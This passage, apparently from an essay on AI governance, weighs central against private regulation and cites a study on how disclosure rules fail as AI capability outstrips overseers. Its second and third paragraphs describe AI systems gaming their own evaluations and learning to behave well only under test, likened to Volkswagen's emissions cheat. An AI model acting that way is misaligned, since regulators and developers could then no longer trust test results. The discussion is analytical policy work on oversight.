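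*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument against having any central regulator. Officials who know less than the companies find it hard not to defer to them. A single regulator would also attract other lobbyists, such as professionals who want a licensed human to check any AI work that competes with theirs. The vaccine panel supports part of this argument, because its binding votes made it worth taking over. But private reviewers do not remove the danger, since developers could choose the most lenient ones.

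AI may also undermine the test itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six existing arrangements for governing AI and ordered them by how far the system's abilities exceeded its overseer's. Mandatory disclosure by companies could solve the problem where the gap was small, but it helped much less where the gap was large and the system either gamed its own evaluation or took part in the oversight. Rost offers this as a hypothesis because the sample was small and could not separate the effect of the gap from that of immature institutions.

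Regulators have dealt with deceptive products before. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to detect official tests and reduce emissions during them, and investigators could find the software. But an AI model might learn to behave well in tests without anyone at the company intending it or knowing. Its developer could then report every test result honestly and still mislead the regulator.
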